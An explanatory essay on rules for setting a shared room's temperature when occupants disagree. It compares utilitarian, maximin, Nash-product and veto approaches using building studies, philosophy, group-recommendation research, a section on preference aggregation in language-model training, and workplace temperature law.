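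Jung and Jazizadeh did compare rules directly, in a simulation. Six of their simulated occupants had comfort profiles based on real people's votes and another 15 had synthetic profiles. The researchers formed every possible group of two to five from the six, and of two to ten from the 15, and applied three strategies to each group:

- The majority strategy starts from an energy-saving temperature, 18 °C in winter or 28 °C in summer, and moves towards comfort step by step until "warmer" and "cooler" votes balance.
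- The summed-gap strategy picks the setting with the smallest total distance from everyone's ideal.
- The sensitivity strategy follows the votes until they balance, and then uses each person's gains and losses in comfort to choose among the settings at which they do.

The majority strategy's result depends on the starting temperature. Jung and Jazizadeh give the example of two people whose ideals are 20.7 and 23.3 °C. Their votes cancel at 21, 22 and 23 °C, so a controller that starts below that range stops at 21 °C, while one that starts above it would stop at 23 °C. This favours the first person in winter and the second in summer, only because the controller stops at the tied temperature that needs the least heating or cooling. The sensitivity strategy has a better basis, because it accounts for how much comfort each person would gain or lose. In a similar example, moving from 21 to 22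 °C would reduce one person's comfort by 48 percentage points and raise the other's by 23, so the controller favours 21 °C.

Taking sensitivity into account led to a statistically significant difference in setpoints in 86% of cases. Each case is a test covering all groups of a given size under given settings, not a single room. The difference was significant in 29 of 48 tests with the real profiles (60%) and 105 of 108 with the synthetic ones (97%). Some of those tests covered more than 6,000 groups, so even a very small temperature difference could count as significant.

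The sensitivity strategy also gave the highest average probability of comfort in most scenarios, and the summed-gap strategy gave the lowest with the real profiles. The sensitivity strategy had an advantage, because only it used the comfort curves on which the researchers scored all three. As groups grew, average comfort fell and the strategies differed less.

The sensitivity strategy is not fully utilitarian either, because it uses sensitivity only when the votes are tied, which never happens in the example office. At 22 °C four people vote for no change and one for warmer, so the controller moves up. At 23 °C four vote for cooler and one for warmer, so it moves back down. With one-degree steps it ends at 22 °C in winter and 23 °C in summer, even if the fifth worker is five or fifty times as sensitive as the others, whereas a utilitarian sum would then move to 26 °C.

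The energy use of such rules depends heavily on the occupants' preferences. Jung and Jazizadeh, in *Energy Saving Potentials of Integrating Personal Thermal Comfort Models*, simulated a small office in summer with the same three strategies and compared them with a fixed 22.5 °C. The summed-gap rule used about 3.7% more energy with six occupants from a pool who liked it cool, and about 3.7% less with six from a pool who liked it warmer. The majority strategy usually used the least energy, because it starts at the energy-saving temperature and stops adjusting as soon as the votes balance. Savings in a field trial may therefore mainly show that the old setpoint was colder than people wanted. The simulations also suggest that detailed personal profiles are most useful in zones with fewer than six people. In crowded zones, the chosen temperature moved towards the average preference, much as if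 the manager had planned for a typical occupant.

### Group comfort studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems try to estimate comfort without asking people. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort*, used cameras to estimate each person's clothing and activity in a test apartment in Seoul. They calculated a predicted vote for each occupant that accounted for position in the room, since position could shift the prediction by as much as 1.26 points. They then combined the predictions in three ways. The first was the median, and the second was an average in which a prediction beyond ±1 is weighted by its square, so a person at −2 has four times the weight of a comfortable one. The third was the median plus the average distance of the predictions from it.

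Suppose four people are at 0 and one is at −2. The median is 0, so the controller would change nothing. The weighted average is −8 / 8 = −1, so the controller would add heat. The third method adds the spread, giving 0 + 0.4 = +0.4, which is on the warm side although the only uncomfortable person is cold. Kim and colleagues added this correction because people often seem comfortable in winter when the model rates them slightly below neutral. But because the method always adds the spread, one very cold person makes the group's score warmer. Kim and colleagues found that satisfaction varied with the method.

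The controller tested in *Design of an Edge-Cloud IoT System for Dynamic Thermal Sensation Control* (2026) minimised the average of all occupants' predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD), calculated from Fanger's formula. The researchers alternated it with a fixed 25 °C setting in two similar classrooms over four days, without telling the occupants which was running. The average vote was −0.12 with the controller and −0.66 with the fixed setting, and the controller used 11.1% less electricity. According to the paper, because Fanger's curve is steep, the method gives priority to people in extreme discomfort and resolves conflicts without "sacrificing the minority".

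Fanger's curve for the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) is steepest at a thermal sensation vote of about ±1.5 and almost flat by ±3, where nearly everyone is dissatisfied. Moving one person from −3 to −2.5 lowers that person's PPD by about 6 points, while moving another from −1.5 to −1 lowers it by about 25. If it could make only one of these changes, a controller that minimises average PPD would help the second person, who was less uncomfortable to begin with.

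The controller also acts only when the average exceeds 10%. In the 20-person classroom, if 19 people are neutral, at 5% each, and one is cold (−3), at 99%, the average is 9.7% and the controller does nothing. The paper reports only group results, so it doesn't show whether anyone was in that position.

Other recent work casts doubt on whether a controller can infer what a person wants from the group they belong to. *OccuReward* (2026), a method for training building controllers with guidance from a language model, uses profiles drawn from a global comfort database. In these profiles, the preferred range is 23.6 to 27.7 °C for men aged 18 to 35, and 21.3 to 23.8 °C for women aged 65 and over, the reverse of what most other evidence suggests about age and sex. The most likely reason is that the ranges are the middle half of the temperatures at which people in each group reported being comfortable,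 so they partly reflect how warm the buildings happened to be. The profile for older women is also based on only 298 records. A utilitarian controller that relied on these profiles could therefore miscalculate total discomfort.

A more careful approach groups people by how they have voted instead of by age or sex, and predicts a newcomer's preferences from those of similar occupants. This would spare the newcomer from casting dozens of votes, but *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) found no support for the claim that such grouping improves predictions. For now, a controller probably has to learn about each person individually to weigh their discomfort.

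### Harsanyi's case for adding up

The best-known defence of adding up people's welfare comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who gave two arguments for it in the 1950s. Imagine that you must set the office temperature before you know which of the five workers you will be, with an equal chance of being each of them. Your expected discomfort at setting x is

E(x) = (1/5) × [d₁(x) + d₂(x) + d₃(x) + d₄(x) + d₅(x)]

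Your expected discomfort is the group's total divided by five, so the temperature that minimises it also minimises the total. The thought experiment is meant to capture impartiality, because someone who cannot tell whose interests are their own has no reason to favour anybody.

Harsanyi's other argument is a theorem with two assumptions. The first is that each worker, and whoever decides for the group, chooses consistently between gambles in the sense of expected utility theory. The second is that the decision-maker is indifferent between two options whenever every worker is. It follows that the decision-maker must rank options by a weighted sum of the workers' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Giving everyone equal weight requires a further judgment about how one person's utility compares with another's, which cannot be made from votes alone.

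Both arguments bear on how to measure discomfort. Suppose a worker can choose between a room that is certainly 2 degrees off and a coin toss between a perfect room and one that is 4 degrees off. If discomfort equals distance from the ideal temperature, the two options are equally good. Most people would probably prefer the certain 2 degrees, which means that large departures bother them more than distance alone suggests. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance, the certain option scores 4 and the coin toss averages (0 + 16) / 2 = 8. On Harsanyi's approach, people with such preferences should get the mean, 22.8 °C, rather than the median.

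Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe how people choose between gambles, and need not measure how well off they are. A cautious worker and a bold one might suffer equally in a cold room but choose differently between gambles on its temperature. Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that a group should rank gambles the way an individual does. Suppose two colleagues want different temperatures and the total discomfort is the same whichever gets their way. Harsanyi's decision-maker is then indifferent between always choosing the same colleague and tossing a coin. Many people would say the coin toss is fairer, because it gives each colleague a chance.

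### The person who loses every day

Diamond's point matters more when the decision repeats. Under summed distances the example office is at 22 °C every working day, because past discomfort does not enter the sum. After 250 days the fifth worker has had 1,000 degree-days of discomfort and the other four have had none. Using the mean helps the fifth worker only slightly, leaving them with 800 degree-days and each of the others with 200. Jung and Jazizadeh cite Shin and colleagues, who raised this objection against majority, mean and median settings and proposed compensating people for repeated losses. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) makes the related point that a seemingly neutral rule can still distribute discomfort unequally within families, because health, sex and income affect what people need.

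A utilitarian can reply that if repeated discomfort is worse than occasional discomfort, the measure should give it more weight. Perhaps the hundredth cold day is harder to bear than the first. If accumulated cold made each degree matter more than four times as much to the fifth worker as to the others, 26 °C would give the lowest total, without any separate principle of fairness. A utilitarian can also object that a compromise at 24 °C raises the total from 4 to 10 and leaves all five people dissatisfied, because each is 2 degrees from their ideal and tolerates only 1.5.

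The point about compromise is strong here because the two tolerance ranges are so far apart. The reply about accumulated discomfort works only if the controller can measure that discomfort, and the voting systems tested so far are poorly suited to doing so. Thermovote kept no record of who had voted. It counted people who stopped voting as neutral for the rest of the day, and afterwards not at all. Someone who loses for months and gives up would gradually drop out of the sum, just when a utilitarian would want to give their discomfort more weight.

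Better records would not settle the whole disagreement. Suppose the fifth worker's discomfort does not build up but stays at 4 degrees on each of the 250 days. A utilitarian would then keep the room at 22 °C all year and think the fifth worker is owed nothing. A critic who thinks the four owe their colleague some relief accepts the same measurements but rejects adding up discomfort to choose the temperature.

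## Protecting the worst-off occupant: the maximin rule

Adding up discomfort leaves the fifth worker 4 degrees too cold every day, because the other four are comfortable. Under the maximin rule, a controller looks at whoever is worst off at each setting and picks the setting at which that person does best. In terms of discomfort, it minimises

M(x) = max{d₁(x), d₂(x), …, dₙ(x)}

"Maximin" is short for "maximise the minimum". The rule is to make the lowest comfort score as high as possible.

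### The rule in the example office

If four workers are comfortable at 22 °C and a fifth at 26 °C, maximin sets the temperature to 24 °C, where each worker is 2 degrees from comfortable. Any other setting would leave at least one of them worse off than that. A utilitarian would reject this compromise because it leaves nobody comfortable and raises total discomfort from 4 degrees, at 22 °C, to 10.

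If everyone is equally sensitive to temperature, the maximin rule sets the room halfway between the lowest and highest preferred temperatures, however many people prefer each. If 99 people want 22 °C and one wants 26 °C, the rule gives 24 °C. Total discomfort, measured as the sum of each person's distance from their preferred temperature, is then 200 degrees, compared with 4 if the room were kept at 22 °C.

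The cost looks smaller if people feel no discomfort at all inside their tolerance range. Suppose discomfort is the distance outside that range. At 24 °C each of the five is half a degree outside, for a total of 2.5. At 22 °C the fifth worker alone is 2.5 degrees outside, so the total is the same, and maximin merely shares it out. (The lowest total on this measure is 1, at 23.5 °C, all of it borne by the fifth worker.)

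Differences in sensitivity change the result more gradually than they do under the utilitarian rule. If each degree counts s times as much for the fifth worker, the maximin temperature is where s × (26 − x) = x − 22:

| Fifth worker's sensitivity | Smallest total of distances | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 22 °C | 24 °C |
| Twice | 22 °C | 24.7 °C |
| Four times | anything from 22 to 26 °C | 25.2 °C |
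| Five times | 26 °C | 25.3 °C |

In the last row, maximin gives the majority a better result than the utilitarian rule does. At 26 °C, the four people who are each 4 degrees too warm are the worst off, so the controller cools the room a little. Maximin protects whoever is worst off, and that need not be the minority. A small error in estimating sensitivity also does less harm under maximin, since going from a factor of four to a factor of five changes the temperature by only about 0.1 °C.

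Maximin sometimes leaves a tie. Suppose a sixth colleague has a fever and feels equally awful, with a discomfort of 5, at any temperature. That colleague is then the worst-off person at every setting from 21 to 27 °C, so maximin cannot choose between those settings. A refinement called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third if there is still a tie, and so on. No setting helps the feverish colleague, so leximin decides based on the others and picks 24 °C. Leximin also never makes someone worse off when nobody else gains, whereas plain maximin can.

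### Rawls's argument

The philosopher John Rawls made the best-known case for maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Like Harsanyi, he asked what people would choose if they did not know which position they would occupy, but he gave them no probabilities, whereas Harsanyi had them assume that each position was equally likely.

Rawls argued that it is reasonable to choose by the worst outcome when the people choosing cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could end up in a position they could hardly accept if they chose differently. He thought these conditions held for the choice of a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. People are born into those institutions and cannot easily leave, and even those who do worst under the agreement must be able to keep to it. He concluded that economic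 inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged, and he ranked this principle below equal basic liberties.

An office thermostat meets the conditions poorly. Someone choosing for the five workers knows the chance of being the fifth is one in five. The workers presumably care about every degree of comfort, not only a guaranteed minimum. For a healthy person, being 4 degrees too cold is unpleasant but far less serious than the loss of liberty Rawls had in mind, and the manager can change the setting tomorrow. Rawls wrote in 1974 that the criterion was "a macro not a micro principle" and that he did not mean it for small-scale cases such as a doctor's treatment of patients.

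Anyone who wants maximin for a room therefore needs a different argument. Thomas Nagel's work on equality suggests choosing the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who has most reason to object to it. At 22 °C the fifth worker can object to being 4 degrees too cold, while at 24 °C nobody can object to more than 2 degrees. Four objections of 2 degrees do not add up to one objection of 8, because nobody suffers 8 degrees of discomfort. This argument applies to a small group as well as to a society, but it depends on refusing to add discomfort across people, and utilitarians dispute that refusal.

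### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi answered Rawls in a 1975 article, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He objected that the rule accepts any loss to others for the smallest gain to the worst-off. He imagined a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one of them. With the drug, the first patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the second, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, and lets the otherwise healthy patient die.

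The same problem can arise with a thermostat. If someone with chills replaces the fifth worker, their discomfort might be 6 at 22 °C and fall by only 0.1 for each degree of warming. A maximin controller would keep heating until the others are as badly off, at about 27.5 °C. The discomfort of the person with chills falls by about half a point, while that of each of the other four rises from 0 to about 5.5.

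Rawls thought such cases unlikely to arise for basic institutions, because arrangements that improve the prospects of the least advantaged usually help other people too. He also replied that maximin is not meant for small-scale decisions. Harsanyi found that unconvincing because he saw no reason for a basic moral principle to depend on scale. Even if Rawls is right about societies, neither reply justifies using maximin in a building controller, because its decisions are small and making one person warmer usually makes another less comfortable.

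A more useful reply gives up absolute priority but still gives more weight to an improvement when it goes to someone who is worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. Minimizing the sum of squared distances has a similar effect, and gives 22.8 °C in the original office. Cubing the distances instead gives 23.3 °C, and as the power rises further, the answer approaches the maximin temperature of 24 °C. In the case of the person who has chills, using squares moves the room by only about 0.15 °C because heating helps them so little, which avoids Harsanyi's objection. But somebody has to decide how much extra weight the worse-off should get.

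### The Nash product

Another compromise is to multiply people's comfort scores and choose the setting with the largest product. The idea comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining in 1950, and the result is known as the Nash product. Give each worker in the original office a comfort score of 4 minus their distance from their ideal. If the room is y degrees above 22 °C, each of the four scores 4 − y and the fifth scores y, so the controller maximises

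(4 − y)⁴ × y

The product is largest, about 84, at y = 0.8, or 22.8 °C. It is 32 at 24 °C and zero at 22 °C, where the fifth worker's score is zero. Because a single zero makes the whole product zero, the controller never leaves anyone at zero if it can avoid it. The other four still have more influence than the fifth because there are more of them.

Multiplying one person's scores by five does not change which setting wins, so nobody has to decide whether a point means more to one worker than to another. The controller does need to know what counts as zero comfort. The figure of 4 in the formula means that comfort runs out 4 degrees from a person's ideal, and other choices give other temperatures:

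| Distance at which comfort reaches zero | Setting with the largest product |
|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 23.7 °C |
| 3 °C | 23.4 °C |
| 4 °C | 22.8 °C |
| 5 °C | 22.2 °C |
| 5.3 °C or more | 22 °C |

The match with the mean, 22.8 °C, results from choosing 4. The Nash product can come close to the maximin answer or equal the utilitarian one, depending on the point at which comfort is set to zero, so people who disagree about the temperature would still have to agree on that zero point.

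*On the Interaction between Personal Comfort Systems and Centralized HVAC Systems* (2017) proposes a penalty based on the product of the comfort deviations in different rooms, to spread discomfort fairly. If the penalty is a plain product, it could instead concentrate discomfort in one room. Two rooms that are each 2 units off have a product of 4, while one room with no deviation and one that is 4 units off have a product of zero, so a controller that minimises the product would choose the unequal result.

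### Little evidence from buildings

No published field trial seems to have tested a controller that minimises the largest individual discomfort in a shared room. The trials of voting systems and the simulations by Jung and Jazizadeh did not include such a rule, so there is no direct evidence of how occupants would react to it or how much energy it would use.

*Humans-in-the-Building* (2024) reports the total discomfort of four users and the discomfort of the worst-off user. When each user tolerated a deviation of 1.5, the largest individual discomfort was 0.26 on the paper's scale. When each tolerated 3, it was about 0.69, and the gap between users was at its widest. The controller let the temperature vary more when users were more tolerant, which left one of them with more discomfort. The paper's test of fairness is whether equal numbers of people feel cold and hot. This protects the worst-off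 occupant less than maximin does, because it ignores how cold or hot people feel.

*Personalised Building Controls Based on Individual Thermal Preferences* (Martinez-Alcaraz, de la Barra and colleagues, 2025) simulated a 48 m² office in Amsterdam with three occupants who wanted different temperatures. The researchers sorted 230 people from a global comfort database into those who tended to want cooler air, those who were content and those who wanted warmer air, then gave each simulated occupant one of these profiles. A controller that adjusted to whoever was in the room achieved 82% of the highest possible comfort on average. One that always aimed at the group's combined preference achieved 76%, and was nearly perfect only when the person who liked it cool was there alone. These averages don't show how the least comfortable person fared when all three were present. The researchers mention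 that an operator could prioritise one type of occupant, but they did not test a rule that protects the worst-off.

### What people choose for a group

More evidence comes from research on group recommendation, in which software suggests a film or restaurant to several people at once. Researchers in this field call the maximin rule "least misery". Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gives an example in which two users rate one option 1 and 9, and another 4 and 4. Adding the ratings favours the first option, by 10 to 8, while least misery favours the second. When Du left language models free to choose, they sometimes followed one rule and sometimes the other.

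*Group modeling* (Masthoff, 2004) reports the classic experiments. Masthoff gave 39 students three imaginary viewers' ratings of ten video clips and asked which clips the three should watch together if they had time for one, two, and so on up to seven. Two of the viewers gave clip A the top score of 10, and the third gave it 1. Seven students chose exactly as averaging would. Five matched least misery exactly, and another six departed from it only at the end. Five more matched a mixed rule, which drops any clip that somebody rates too low and then averages the ratings of the rest.

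The rules often agree on the first few clips, so a match does not prove that a student was using that rule. But the students' reasons, and how often they avoided clip A, suggest that many wanted to spare the third viewer. Some went further than maximin would, with eight students choosing a clip rated 6, 6 and 5 before one rated 6, 9 and 7, although two viewers preferred the second clip and the other liked both equally. Two of these students said they looked at the gaps between ratings. They seem to have valued equality for its own sake, whereas leximin would always choose the second clip.

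Masthoff then showed 22 university staff the sequences that different rules produce, and asked how satisfied each viewer would be on a scale from 1 to 7. Only the sequence made by multiplying the ratings, as the Nash product does, got at least a 4 for every viewer from everyone who judged it. The least-misery sequence contained five of the same six clips, but ended with one rated 6, 6 and 5 instead of one rated 10, 3 and 7. Participants apparently preferred ending with one viewer's favourite, even if another disliked it, to ending with a clip nobody loved. Masthoff dropped least misery from her list of promising rules, which was a strong conclusion to draw from one set of ratings and seven or eight judges per sequence. Also, a viewer who dislikes one clip has others to look forward to, unlike someone who sits at the same temperature all day.

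The stakes also affect which rule people prefer. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a study in which people tended to favour least misery for major decisions, such as choosing a car or an apartment, and averaging for restaurants and films. This fits Rawls's view that the worst outcome should matter most when it would be hard to accept. Office temperature is hard to classify this way because one cold day is minor, but the same desk may be cold for years.

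More recent studies are larger and ask directly about fairness. Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, ran two of them, with 399 and 288 participants, and found that the best rule depended on how preferences were spread within the group. When one member disagreed with all the others, the worst results came from "most pleasure", which picks whatever option has the highest rating from any one person. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, repeated the design of the second study with 284 new participants. Each saw four imaginary groups of five people and a restaurant chosen for each group, and rated the choice from −3 to 3. The average scores for four of the rules were:

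| Rule | Fair to everyone | Members will be satisfied | Members will agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Adding ratings | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Participants did not think least misery was fairer than adding up. The difference of 0.03 is tiny next to the spread of individual answers, and the choice of rule had no significant overall effect on perceived fairness, although its effect did depend on the make-up of the group. Participants were judging groups they didn't belong to, so the person who loses may see fairness differently. The imaginary groups had also eaten out together three times already, which may have made taking turns more appealing.

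Least misery can also be hard to explain honestly. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) reports an experiment with 271 people on groups that had one dissenting member. Its explanation for this rule was that nobody in the group "has a real problem with" the restaurant. The same explanation would be false in the example office at 24 °C, where all five workers have a problem. The rule minimizes the worst complaint, but that complaint may still be serious.

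### Training a language model to serve the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the maximin rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is trained to write answers the reward model scores highly. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model must fit some groups badly when their preferences differ. The minimum mismatch between the reward model and a group's preferences grows as those preferences become more distinctive and as the group's share of the data shrinks.

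The method first sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups are stable. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the language model to raise that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

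In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin version produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a good result, but the conflict was easier to resolve than one over room temperature, because a review can be both positive and short, while a room can't be at both 22 and 26 °C.

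In a larger test, GPT-4 stood in for the human judges and compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. On one pair of opposed preferences, with ten majority users for each minority user, the answers from ordinary training won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. With maximin training, they won 57.5% and 60%. Because the majority lost nothing, this test doesn't show what the rule would do when protecting one group makes another worse off. The method also protects groups rather than individuals, so someone with unusual wishes whom the software sorts into a large group has no more protection than the fifth worker has under an average.

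According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), ordinary training in idealised conditions handles disagreement like the Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. This tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, but it gives no guarantee to a minority. In the example office, with whole-degree settings from 22 to 26 °C, a Borda count would choose 22 °C. The paper also discusses "Nash learning", which trains directly on people's comparisons without first turning them into a single score. Despite its name, it does not maximise the Nash product.

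Much of the newer work tries to avoid a single compromise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes models that present the range of views people hold, models that adopt a particular perspective on request, and models that give each answer as often as people in a population would. All three are possible because a language model can write more than one answer. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences can still be useful when a system has to choose a single action, as a thermostat always does.

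## Letting one person block a setting: vetoes and protected limits

Even under maximin, someone may end up in a room they find unbearable. A veto rule excludes every setting that any one person finds unacceptable. If person i has the ideal temperature pᵢ and tolerates tᵢ degrees either way, the permitted settings are all those for which

max(pᵢ − tᵢ) ≤ x ≤ min(pᵢ + tᵢ)

The allowed temperatures run from the highest of everyone's lower limits to the lowest of everyone's upper limits. One person's limit therefore restricts a hundred colleagues as much as it restricts four. If more than one temperature is allowed, the controller needs another rule to choose among them, such as the averaging in Masthoff's mixed rule for video clips.

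Suppose everyone in the example office tolerates 2 °C above or below their preferred temperature. The four accept 20 to 24 °C and the fifth accepts 24 to 28 °C, so 24 °C is the only permitted setting, which is also the maximin answer. With the original tolerance of 1.5 °C, the ranges do not meet, so no setting is permitted.

### When the ranges do not overlap

A room always has some temperature, so a veto rule needs a fallback for when people have blocked every setting. Whoever picks the fallback largely decides the outcome, even though the rule appears to give each worker equal power. Suppose the fallback is to leave the thermostat at 22 °C. The four workers then lose nothing by blocking every warmer setting they dislike. Even if everyone really tolerates a 2 °C difference, one of the four could claim to tolerate only 1.9 °C, which would block the only setting all five accept and return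 the room to 22 °C. If the fallback were 26 °C, the fifth worker could use the same tactic to get 26 °C.

The controller simulated in *Humans-in-the-Building* takes signals from each person's remote control, which has buttons for cold, comfortable and hot that count as +1, 0 and −1. It adds up the signals and looks for temperatures at which the sum is zero. When everyone's tolerance ranges overlap, those are exactly the temperatures that nobody objects to, and the controller picks the one closest to the outdoor temperature to save energy. The four simulated users wanted 17, 18, 19.5 and 20 °C. If each tolerated 3 °C either way, the permitted range was 17 to 20 °C. If each tolerated only 1.5 °C, it shrank to 18.5 °C alone.

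With narrower tolerances, no temperature falls within everyone's range, and a sum of zero means only that as many people feel cold as feel hot. At a tolerance of 1 °C, for example, the controller would accept temperatures from 18.5 °C to just under 19 °C, where the person who wants 17 °C is too hot and the person who wants 20 °C is too cold. Each person no longer has a veto, because the controller accepts temperatures that two of the four people reject.

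This fallback fails in the example office because the sum is never zero. It is +1 from 20.5 to 23.5 °C, where only the fifth worker is uncomfortable, and drops to −3 above that, where the four are too hot and the fifth is still too cold. A system that heated whenever the sum was positive and cooled whenever it was negative would hover around 23.5 °C, the warmest temperature the four accept. That would be a reasonable result for the fifth worker, but only because of how the signals happen to add up. The simulated group had two people on each side, so the simulation did not test the controller on a lone dissenter.

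### Vetoes by preference, need and rule

A veto on a setting can be based on preference, need or a rule. In a veto by preference, someone declares a temperature unacceptable and doesn't have to justify it. A veto by need is based on illness, disability or pregnancy, and an employer or a court may ask for evidence. A veto by rule comes from a law, a standard or an earlier agreement, and applies whoever is in the room. Legal temperature limits are the clearest example of a protected limit, a bound on settings that no majority may cross.

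Countries set these limits very differently. Spain requires 17 to 27 °C in rooms where people do sedentary office work, and 14 to 25 °C where they do light physical work (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1997). British employers must provide a "reasonable" temperature, but there is no legal maximum. Under an official code of practice, "reasonable" normally means at least 16 °C, or 13 °C for work with a lot of physical effort, according to *What the law says*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. The United States has no federal rule on office temperature, according to the training company OSHAcademy, though the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recommends 68 to 76 °F (20 to 24.4 °C).

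The Spanish and British limits would not settle the dispute in the example office, because both countries allow any temperature from 22 to 26 °C. The Spanish range leaves ten degrees open to dispute. These laws guard against extremes that could harm almost anyone, rather than protecting a person with unusual needs.

A limit can even work against such a person. The British Safety Council's *Legal maximum working temperature* reports that British unions want a legal maximum of 30 °C, or 27 °C for strenuous work, and describes a petition for a maximum of 25 °C in all workplaces. The petition's limit would make the fifth worker's ideal temperature illegal, as would the Spanish limit if the five did light physical work instead of desk work. HSE plans to consult the public on changes to its code, including the parts on temperature, but the consultation had not yet opened in early September, according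 to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026).

### What disability law adds

Disability law gives individuals something weaker than a veto. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer must make reasonable changes for a disabled worker unless they would cause "undue hardship". American guidance on the Act, the *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, uses a thermostat as an example. If a worker asks for a warmer room and the change would make it "unduly hot" for colleagues or customers, the employer can probably refuse. The employer must still provide another solution if one exists that avoids the hardship, which might be a different desk or a personal heater.

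The guidance also restricts which objections from colleagues count. An employer cannot refuse because other workers fear or dislike the disability, or because the change lowers their morale without affecting their ability to do their jobs. Suppose the fifth worker has a circulatory illness and asks for 26 °C. That is 4 degrees warmer than the other four prefer, so the employer would have a good case for refusing. A request for 23.5 °C would be much harder to refuse, because all four find that temperature acceptable and the fifth worker's need outweighs their mild preference for 22 °C.

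Needs can also conflict with each other. In *Mr A Kalam v Care and Repair Leeds Ltd*, a British employment tribunal case, a worker's condition required a cool room, so the door and window stayed open and the radiator stayed off. The tribunal accepted that the cold air put Mr Kalam, who shared the office, at a disadvantage, and that his employer knew it. It still had to decide whether the company had failed to take reasonable steps to avoid this. Two facts were relevant: Mr Kalam had asked to sit there knowing about his colleague's condition, and his manager had agreed only on a trial basis. If each of them had held an absolute veto on medical grounds, a controller might have had no permitted setting, as with the five workers.

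At least two other British workers have lost claims over cold workplaces. In *Disability discrimination appeal unravels as woolly hat man left in cold*, Charlton (2009) describes a jobcentre employee who said he needed at least 27 °C and objected when his employer took away a portable heater. The Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed his case. Keystone Law's *When are employers required to make reasonable adjustments?* (2026) describes a frozen-food worker who handled products at 0 to 5 °C and was later diagnosed with Raynaud's syndrome, which can restrict blood flow to the fingers and toes in the cold. A tribunal dismissed her claim. Both cases concerned an employer's duties to one person, and neither establishes a right to set the temperature for a whole room.

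### Complaints as an informal veto

Many buildings have no veto rule but operate as if they had one, because the manager changes the temperature until people stop complaining. Lam, Yuan and Wang (2014), in *An Occupant-participatory Approach for Thermal Comfort Enhancement and Energy Conservation in Buildings*, write that operators in Hong Kong put avoiding complaints ahead of saving energy, so they set low temperatures for the entire building unless someone makes a special request. This effectively lets the people who overheat most easily block warmer settings. People who are too cold have the same power only if they complain, and many dissatisfied occupants never do.

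Lam and colleagues base this description on their knowledge of the industry and did not measure managers' motives, but the settings they found fit it. Their university kept its rooms cooler in summer (22 °C) than in winter (24 °C). One commercial office also used 22 °C in summer. During a week at that setting, the 13 people in one room cast 403 votes on how warm or cool they felt, and about 45% of the votes fell outside the range from slightly cool to slightly warm.

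Lam and colleagues then used a model of each occupant's comfort to set the temperature for another working week. The setpoint rose by 1.75 °C on average, and 89% of 334 votes fell inside the comfortable range. Twelve of the 13 people had a median vote of neutral, compared with one before. The researchers calculated that the room's air-conditioning units used 18% less energy, assuming other conditions were the same. This matches their cited rule of thumb that each degree changes energy use by about 10%. In a simulation of the whole campus over a year, the saving was 23%.

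Their trial with 87 students in a lecture theatre is less convincing. In the first hour, at a fixed 21.5 °C, no more than about 40% were comfortable at any point. In the second hour, with the model in control, about 90% were comfortable from the start. But the students had come in from 31.4 °C before the first hour, and 25 of them voted "hot" on arrival. By the second hour they had been sitting for some time, so many would probably have felt better at any setting.

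The office trial suggests that a cautious setpoint can waste energy and leave many people uncomfortable. It does not show that one persistent complainer can control a whole zone. This could plausibly happen where a manager adjusts the thermostat after each call, because whoever calls most often would have the most influence, but no field study seems to have measured how often it does.

By contrast, the system that replaced the cautious setpoint can exclude people with unusual preferences. It finds the temperature with the least total discomfort and checks whether enough people, such as 80%, would be comfortable. If not, it drops the person whose preferred temperature is furthest away and tries again. In the example office, it would stop at 22 °C straight away because four of the five workers would be comfortable, which meets the 80% target. With a 90% target, it would drop the fifth worker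 from the calculation and still choose 22 °C. When Lam and colleagues surveyed participants afterwards, few minded that the system recorded their preferences. Participants worried more that it would leave them out when several people shared a room.

### Who gains from a power to block

A veto makes most sense when a setting could do someone serious harm. Suppose cold triggers painful attacks in one worker. If the controller adds up everyone's discomfort, enough colleagues who are slightly too warm could outweigh that worker's pain, whereas a veto holds however many colleagues there are. A veto also removes the need to compare one person's pain with another's irritation.

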